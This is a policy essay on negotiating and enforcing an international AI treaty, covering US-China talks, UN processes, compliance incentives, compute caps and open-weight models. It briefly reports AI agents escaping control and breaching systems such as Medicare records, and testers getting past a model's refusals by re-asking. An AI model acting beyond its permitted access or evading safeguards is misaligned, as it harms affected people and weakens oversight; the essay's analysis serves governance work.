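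Companies often resist AI laws once they are proposed. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, arguing that it created legal uncertainty. The following month, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support American candidates friendly to the industry and oppose a patchwork of state laws. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. These disputes were about European and American rules, so they do not establish how the same companies would respond to a treaty, but they suggest that companies that support "safeguards" in general may oppose a specific treaty article with penalties.

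Companies can also support binding rules for selfish reasons. A developer that wants more time for testing may fear that a rival will release its model first, and a treaty would bind the rival too. Large developers may also favor mandatory tests that they can afford but that would ruin a small competitor. Neither motive makes the rules bad, but governments should not let the largest companies write the technical annex. Chip makers have different interests, because a cap on training could reduce their sales.

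### A hotline, and a meeting nobody has confirmed

The United States and China address runaway AI directly only in their bilateral talks. The first round was in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that at a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round in November.

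*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House treated the November round as the first meeting, while China counted it as the second.

It is unclear whether the November round happened. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gave the date beforehand as 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article, still described the meeting on 24 November as due that month. Neither government appears to have publicly confirmed it since then. They may have met quietly or postponed the talks. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the dialogue was planned as a separate event between officials. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal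 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The incident channel also seems unfinished. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command. He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable agents, and cyber and biological weapons held by non-state actors, as possible subjects.

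The Chinese agenda overlaps with this. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three aims for the two sides: to define and grade serious risks, to settle which incidents to report and how quickly, and to give more countries a voice. It also proposes consequences for a government that fails to report. Neither side's published list includes a requirement to be able to shut systems down.

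Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to choose incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would not cover the Medicare breach, which did little damage.

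A good channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent got into the control system of a Chinese power station, China might reasonably suspect an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. A call within an hour, followed by the agent's logs, would be a start. But the caller would have to reveal something about a company's systems, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect such information.

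The talks could still fail for reasons unrelated to AI, because officials hold them as part of the trade negotiations and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

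The outcome on military AI in Shenzhen supports their caution. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions, but neither government put this into a written statement, according to VOA. China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Xi had agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the principle has survived a change of US president. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

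### From Geneva to Bridgetown and New York

The UN process is much broader and moves more slowly. In June 2026 its scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The first Global Dialogue followed in July. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries that took part had never joined a discussion on AI before. The second dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

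At the end of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not do this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop it within a year, or by November 2027.

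That deadline looks optimistic for a treaty, but Guterres did not necessarily ask for one. Berliner Zeitung reports that he wants compatible national approaches, and that the UN had said beforehand that the summit would not produce uniform world rules. The newspaper describes the hosts' declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

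The next step is an informal General Assembly meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, intended to build political support for the May Dialogue. Governments could use the meeting to say whether they support Singapore's convention. A resolution opening negotiations, which the legislators want, would have to come later. It could pass without American or Chinese votes, but both countries could then stay away from the talks.

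### What the autonomous-weapons talks suggest

The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest test so far of whether governments will accept binding rules on AI. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, but the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons extended the talks to 2028 without promising a binding text.

The seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups put most of the blame for that week's obstruction on Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both countries develop such weapons and want more freedom to do so. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark of the Future of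 Life Institute complained that states had decided only to keep talking "for the 14th year".

The consensus rule strongly affected this result. If a draft obliges states to "negotiate a legally binding instrument" and one of the 128 parties objects, the chair can only drop the phrase or end the week without an agreement. Everyone can accept "elaborate" because supporters can hope it will lead to a treaty and opponents can assume it won't. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough if all the parties had voted, and nearly 100 countries say they want a treaty.

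However, changing the voting rule would not have changed what Russia and the United States want. Supporters of a ban on landmines left the same forum in the 1990s and wrote the Mine Ban Convention in about a year, without needing everyone's consent. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. The treaty still did a lot of good because many other countries had laid mines. An AI treaty without those three countries, though, would leave out most frontier developers.

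Requiring consensus does not always prevent a ban, either. In 1995 the parties to the same convention agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army depended on them. Governments may be willing to give up a weapon they don't yet value, which is a reason to agree on AI early, though it may already be too late for autonomous weapons.

Dwan considers the diplomacy of military AI distinct from that of AI governance in general, and the difference probably matters most for bioterrorism. Unlike a treaty on autonomous weapons, a duty to check DNA orders takes nothing away from armies, and every government is a possible victim of bioterrorism. Armed forces also want the most capable models, so the failure in Geneva is a worse sign for limits on those models than for a biological rule.

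### Lewis's three conditions

Lewis thinks any agreement on AI requires that the main powers see the same danger, that they agree it calls for action, and that not too many of them take part in the negotiations. His model is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into a generation of arms agreements.

Governments have begun to agree about the danger, but only partly. American and Chinese officials both talk about agents that escape control, and the incidents of summer 2026 gave them real cases to discuss. But nobody died in those incidents, and stolen passwords frighten leaders less than the missiles in Cuba did. Trump has also described AI as "almost completely good", whereas Guterres thinks models must not advance faster than people's ability to control their safety. The Chinese commentary points out that the two sides have not yet defined a "major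 risk". Governments are probably closer to agreeing about bioterrorism, which they have regarded as a danger for decades.

Lewis wrote at the end of August that China and Russia appeared unwilling to have serious discussions with the United States about AI's risks. Within a month, China had held such discussions and agreed to an incident channel. But it is much easier for the two countries to agree to tell each other about accidents than to agree to prevent them, and neither has offered to delay a model or admit an inspector. Lewis was too pessimistic about talks, but his judgement still seems right about limits on development.

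There is good evidence for keeping the group small. Two governments agreed on an incident channel at one summit, while 128 have spent more than a decade without agreeing to negotiate. Lewis argues that each additional participant makes agreement harder, so the UN is the wrong place to begin. But a small group does not guarantee a written agreement, since the same two governments could not, or did not want to, put their understanding on military AI in writing.

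Supporters of universal membership have a good reply. Guterres says only the UN, where every country has a seat, has the legitimacy to lead a reform of global governance. Parliamentarians for Global Action adds that countries without large AI developers already use AI in public services and important infrastructure, but have no say in how companies build it. An agreement between the United States and China would also not oblige a data centre in a third country to stop an agent, or a DNA supplier there to check its customers.

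The Cold War suggests a compromise in which a few governments negotiate, almost any country can join, and the rules that are hardest to verify are left for later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In July, they and Britain took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other countries soon signed it. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the three governments could not agree on inspections.

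An AI treaty could follow the same course, with the United States and China agreeing first on incident reports and biological safeguards. Other countries might then see the text as a deal between the powerful, as many see the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two powers could reduce that risk by consulting Singapore, the EU and some poorer countries before finalizing the wording, and by including help with computing power and testing in the treaty.

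### When would a government keep its promise?

Governments that share a fear may still race, because each worries that the other will secretly carry on. A simple formula shows when keeping the treaty is the better choice. Let *R* be the value to a government of a treaty that both sides respect, *T* the value of cheating without being caught, and *P* the value of what it is left with if the other side finds out. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth (1 − *d*) × *T* + *d* × *P* on average. Restraint pays if *R* is at least as large, which means that

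*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The values below are invented. In every row *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, and only the reward for cheating changes.

| What the government believes | *T* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| A secret training run would give it a decisive lead over its rival | 9 | 75% |
| A secret run would give it a useful lead | 5 | 50% |
| A secret run would give it a lead, but it might lose control of the model | 3.5 | 20% |
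| Its DNA companies would save a little money by not checking customers | 3.1 | 5% |

The second and third rows show why warnings about losing control matter to diplomacy. If a government comes to fear its own secret project, the treaty can work with much weaker inspections. A president who thinks AI is almost completely good is closer to the first row, and the treaty would then need inspections that nobody can provide today. The last row helps explain why a biological rule is more realistic. A government gains very little by breaking it, so even occasional checks should be enough.

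Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable with talks. But a leader who expects to win the race also gives up more by stopping, so *T* is higher. McGuire points out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither side therefore has much reason to accept the present ranking as final.

The formula assumes that the rival complies. Suppose the government in the second row thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is already cheating unnoticed, and that its own restraint would then be worth nothing. On average, its restraint is worth 0.7 × 3, or 2.1. If the values of cheating stay the same, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from 50% to about 73%. Even a government that would prefer to comply therefore needs good evidence that its rival is complying.

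Repeated inspections help, but only if cheating takes long enough. A 20% chance of detection each year adds up to about 49% over three years, just short of the 50% needed in the second row. A government that finished its secret model in six months would face only about a 10% chance. A harsher response to cheating would also help. If *P* fell from 1 to −1, a 33% chance of detection would be enough to deter the government in the second row, provided it believed the others would carry out the punishment.

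## How could it be enforced and kept up to date?

Inspections deter cheating only if a government expects to be punished if caught. Earlier treaties have relied on fines, trade bans, UN sanctions and occasionally air strikes, and most of these work far better against companies and small countries than they would against the United States or China. An AI convention would also have to update its rules much faster than those treaties did, because a limit that is strict when governments sign it may be too loose by the time it takes effect.

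### Penalties, trade and markets

National law is the easiest means of enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite the American law of 1998 that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to US companies and citizens. Such laws bind people whom no treaty binds, but prosecutors can apply them too broadly. They used the 1998 law against a woman who had spread chemicals on the mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it did not cover her case. Fines for AI companies would have to be large. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. That might deter a company from neglecting the rules to save time or money, but not from breaking them at its own government's request.

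When a government is at fault, the other members can suspend its rights under the treaty. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to take away Syria's vote and its right to hold office, after investigators found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Syria had still not fully declared its weapons when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. An AI convention could withhold more important benefits than a vote, such as help with testing or a share of a computing fund. But it should keep sending incident warnings to the suspended country, because an agent loose in that country's networks may spread to another country's.

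Trade restrictions have worked better. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, barred its members from importing the listed chemicals from non-members, and later from exporting to them. Every UN member state eventually joined, partly because of these restrictions and partly because manufacturers found substitutes and a fund paid poorer countries' costs. Scher and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, under which only treaty members could own large clusters of AI chips. So few companies make these chips that a refusal to sell would hurt most countries immediately. It would hurt China less each year, because its developers are already moving to Chinese chips.

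The treaty would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips but is not a UN member and probably could not sign. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), yet accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Governments can also keep a product out of their markets when its maker's country has not joined. Under the main treaty on pollution from ships, for example, members must treat vessels from non-member countries no more favourably than their own, and they can detain a ship until its owner repairs it. Shipowners therefore have a reason to comply wherever their ships are registered. An AI convention could similarly bar companies from selling access to a model that no independent evaluator had tested. A developer with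 half its customers abroad would take that seriously, but the ban would be hard to enforce against models that people can download.

### The Security Council and the use of force

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on any country unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them, and it has done so against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Sanctions probably helped most with Iran, where the Council also offered relief and lifted most of them after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme. The Council failed over Syria because Russia protected it, vetoing the renewal in November 2017 of a UN inquiry that had blamed Syria for a sarin attack. The United States and China, whose developers matter most, could also veto any sanctions against themselves.

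The draft by Scher and colleagues would permit force as a last resort. An accused government would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council could then order more monitoring, demand that the government give up chips or call for sanctions. If a party had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the site. The attacking party would have to publish what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

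The draft has a serious enforcement gap. The Executive Council could not act without both American and Chinese consent, so either government could block a finding against itself. If relations between them broke down, each could claim a right under the draft to attack the other, and both have nuclear weapons. The draft bases this right on self-defence under the UN Charter, which refers to an "armed attack", and many international lawyers would deny that a training run is one.

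Force has also tended to end inspections. After American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998, UN inspectors stayed out for almost four years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. An attack on a data centre could also end inspections, and it would destroy the chips but not a copy of the model stored elsewhere.

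Fines and restrictions on market access should usually be enough to enforce rules on keeping agent logs and screening DNA orders, since no government would start a war over violations of these rules.

### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring an inspection agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would withdraw. The treaty allows this on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor.

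That agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, since it had already served almost all of its notice period in 1993. The other members never agreed whether this withdrawal was legal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

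Sanctions made North Korea's nuclear programme more expensive but did not stop it. Other governments had nearly four years to react between its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test. A country that left an AI treaty with 10,000 chips could exceed the training cap proposed by Scher and colleagues in about three days. A notice period would matter little if the country kept its chips and ignored the notice period, as North Korea ignored the one in its treaty.

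For this reason their draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. They found no real precedent for such a duty, and a country that leaves because it wants a more powerful model is unlikely to obey. As alternatives, they mention chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences, and putting the most important sites in third countries, which could confiscate them. The United States and China could even install switches that let each shut down the other's chips. Such arrangements would penalise leaving without a war, but they would also give a hostile government a way to cripple a country that had complied. Under a more modest convention, members could cut off a departing state's access to new chips and their markets. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws remains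 responsible for earlier breaches.

Countries that never join are in a stronger legal position. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT and built nuclear weapons without breaking it. In 2008 the countries that supply nuclear technology exempted India from their trade restrictions, largely because the United States wanted India as a partner. A country with cheap electricity and influential allies might expect a similar exception for its data centres, so the convention should require a vote of all the parties before anyone grants one.

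### Open-weight models

All these measures act on a government, a company or a site. They cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the rules have to be enforced before the weights are published.

Governments would have little time to act. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, Epoch AI, May 2026) found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average, measured on an index that combines many tests. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. MIRI's draft would also give governments four months just to find and gather their chips.

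*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, measured only hacking ability. It found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows what the models could do against a well-protected company.

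The gap may also have widened since then. AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was well behind the latest closed models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not block the writing of attack code or offensive operations.

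The case for restricting the release of model weights is that a mistake is permanent. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its users, ban some of them, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The safeguards built into the model are often easy to remove. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals on some tasks by asking again a few times.

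Openness has benefits, though. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can examine how the model works. Open models are also often much cheaper to use. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, although Opus got further. Nobody can take away a downloaded model, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days in June. Governments that fear such dependence will not want a treaty that leaves them only hosted American or Chinese models. Closed models are not necessarily safe, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

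Both arguments are good, but they apply to different models. Most open-weight models are probably not dangerous enough to justify a ban, but the few that are should not be available to download. Independent tests before release, like those proposed above for biological misuse, could identify these few. If a model failed the tests with its safeguards removed, its developer could host it but not release the weights, and could apply again later.

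How much a delay helps depends on the danger. If a model can find security flaws, a six-month delay may give software companies time to repair many of them. If it can help someone make a new virus, six months is too short to produce a vaccine for everyone, so the restriction might have to last for years.

The parties could fine a developer that published too early and order websites to remove its model, but copies would remain. They would also need China to join, because all the open-weight models in these tests came from Chinese companies. Even then, one capable developer in a non-member country could still publish the kind of model that the parties had agreed to hold back.

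### How a compute limit ages

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, after three years, developers could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP over that time to give the same protection. In general, if training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, a cap that starts at *C* has to fall to *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years.

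Researchers disagree widely about *g*. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's ability is *k* × log *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

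The answer depends heavily on *k*. One family of Llama models gives a factor of 4, another gives 20, and the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the best algorithms for their time, they got about 9.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× per year from the falling price of running open models, which measures training less directly. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this is close to two other estimates, including Amodei's guess of about 4×. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. The 60× figure may be too high if developers tuned small models for the tests or trained them on larger models' answers. But someone trying to get around a cap could use the same methods.

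| Estimate | Gain each year | Compute needed halves every | What a cap of 10^25 would have to become after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 7½ months | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, leading models | 6 times | 4½ months | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 times | 4 months | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Even a correct average could mislead, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Developers can also improve a model without much further training. Ansari describes how a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer when someone uses it, and a cap on training does not count that reasoning.

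Drafters would also have to decide what the limit is for, because that affects whether it should rise or fall over time. A limit meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient, but one meant to pick out the few most capable models for testing may have to rise, because cheaper chips let more developers cross it each year. Governments that set one number for both purposes would argue at every review about which way to move it.

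Lowering the cap on training compute works only for a while. Compute limits would probably be unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Duties to keep logs, stop agents or check DNA customers do not become outdated in this way, because they do not depend on how much compute a model took to train.

### Years from signature to force

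The main weapons treaties all entered into force more than a year and a half after opening for signature. The last two columns show how much less compute a given model would need by the end of such a wait.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Wait | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1 year 8 months | 6 times less | 20 times less |
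| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | March 1975 | Almost 3 years | 26 times less | 200 times less |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months | 111 times less | About 2,200 times less |

If a treaty signed in August 2022 took as long to come into force as the chemical convention did, it would take effect in December 2026. Its text would predate ChatGPT by three months. That timeline excludes negotiations, which lasted more than a decade for the chemical convention.

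Treaties with fewer requirements can take effect much faster. The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents took effect a month after it opened for signature, because it needed the consent of only three states. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China. Drafters of an AI convention would be tempted to require ratification by those two countries as well, since a cap on training would achieve little without them, but then either one could keep the treaty from taking effect. A rule on incident reports could take effect with three members and still be useful to them.

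### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

The usual remedy is to put permanent duties in the articles and numbers in a technical annex that is easier to change. This helps, but changing an annex can still be too slow. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Members agreed to add such agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack, even though no member opposed it in the end. A compute limit that became three times looser each year would be about 12 times too loose after 27 months.

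The Montreal Protocol has a stronger procedure. If its members cannot reach consensus, they can tighten the deadlines for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The new deadlines bind every member six months after notification, without ratification. This procedure would suit updates to the list of tests for biological misuse or the time limits for answering an alarm. The United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries use it to lower a cap on their own developers.

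In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the old, looser limit would return after thirty days unless both powers approved the change. Full review conferences would meet only every three years.

Under an automatic schedule, the cap could instead fall by two thirds every year unless the parties agreed to stop it, so the treaty would keep working during a deadlock. The danger is that the schedule might assume the wrong rate of progress. If training became 6 times as efficient each year instead of 3, the cap would be 8 times too high after three years, and if progress stopped, the schedule would ban harmless research. Independent scientists should therefore measure progress at least twice a year and correct the schedule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using tests of models' abilities for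 this, though it calls them too unreliable to trigger a pause on their own. Scholefield and colleagues cite two researchers who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

Governments already delegate such decisions at home. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, and Biden's executive order on AI let the US commerce secretary revise its threshold. States are more reluctant to give this power to an international body, and often insist on a right to opt out. Members of the World Health Organization can reject changes to the International Health Regulations, and in July 2025 the United States rejected a set of amendments that most other members accepted. An AI convention with the same opt-out would get new standards quickly, but they might not apply in the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

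Governments could start some duties before the convention enters into force, because the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 this way for more than forty years, and Syria did the same with the Chemical Weapons Convention for a month in 2013 before its membership took effect. A government can usually end provisional application by giving notice, and many constitutions do not allow it for duties that need a new law. Contact points and incident warnings mostly need staff and telephones, so governments could start those on the day they sign. Shutdown orders and criminal penalties would have to wait until parliaments approve them.

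## Could smaller agreements, standards or national laws do the same?

Governments can already regulate AI without a convention, through a regional treaty, national laws, voluntary promises from companies and technical standards. Their value depends on whom they bind, what they require, who checks compliance, and whether they cover agents, shutdown or biological misuse. Some are good substitutes for part of a convention, especially for testing models before release, but none would have given Australia a right to a prompt warning about the Medicare breach.

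### The Council of Europe's convention

The closest thing to a global AI treaty is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database at Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. They included the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China, and only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. More than two years after it opened, it was still four short, and at least three of those four must come from Council members because the EU is not one.

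Even in force, the Council of Europe's convention would require little on oversight, shutdown or bioterrorism. Under Article 8, governments must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" (Council of Europe, 2024), but each government decides what is adequate. Under another article, they must consider whether to ban uses that they find incompatible with human rights. The convention does not require anyone to be able to shut a system down, and it has no rule on biological weapons. Governments would supervise their own companies and report to meetings of the parties.

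The convention also has three exemptions. A government need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and national defence falls outside it. The third exemption covers research and development on unreleased systems, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters a lot for agents because, as Biometric Update points out, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best-known incidents of 2026 all happened in testing. A lawyer could argue that the convention still covers the Medicare breach, since an agent that gets that close to health records threatens people's privacy. It would be harder to argue that it covers the theft of Hugging Face's code.

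Companies may escape most of the duties too. Each government chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, the EU will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear coverage of the private sector makes the law less predictable. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raise serious questions about whether anyone can enforce them.

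That criticism is fair if the convention is meant to control frontier developers, but this was never its main aim. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not expressly regulate markets. It could, for example, stop a government from using AI to decide asylum claims in secret, but it is a poor substitute for rules on agents, shutdown and bioterrorism.

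### Macron's Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Security covers all three subjects but is not legally binding. French president Emmanuel Macron launched it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting of about fifty people, some joining by video. The leaders of eight other countries, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, took part, as did executives from seven AI companies. The US Treasury secretary also took part, but this did not commit the United States to anything.

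ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes what the signatories promised. Developers will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and set up ways to interrupt them. The evaluations will focus especially on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. All signatories will publish the non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public repository.

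The French presidency's communiqué sets no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A way to "interrupt" a model could therefore be a switch the company tests twice a year or a procedure nobody has tried.

Two weeks later, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also argued that agreeing to the principles should be a condition of access to markets, dpa-AFX reports. This could make the Call much stronger, but it would require little of companies if a signature were enough. If a company had to show that an independent evaluator had tested its model and watched it being switched off, the Call would work like a licence. Governments would need to pass laws to require such proof.

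A smaller agreement or national law would also need to cover a big market. If Sierra Leone alone turned away an untested model, its own businesses would probably suffer more than the developer. The EU could credibly threaten to turn one away, although European companies would also suffer if they lost the best American models.

### Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing

The EU already sets conditions for access to its market through the AI Act, which applies to anyone who places a model there, wherever they are based, and to some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

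The Commission can evaluate a model itself and can require its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is 7% or €35 million for practices that the act bans, such as manipulating people in harmful ways.

The EU AI Act is the strongest of the substitutes, because it binds foreign companies and a public authority checks them. It covers biological misuse and the withdrawal of a deployed model. However, the Commission can remove a model only from Europe, so in the hospital case it could not make a data centre on another continent stop the agent. The act also exempts military and national security systems. It generally exempts research and testing before release too, although the Commission expects developers of the most capable models to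 assess risks from the start of training.

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier developers come mainly from the states. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and has stricter duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about 17 hours of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

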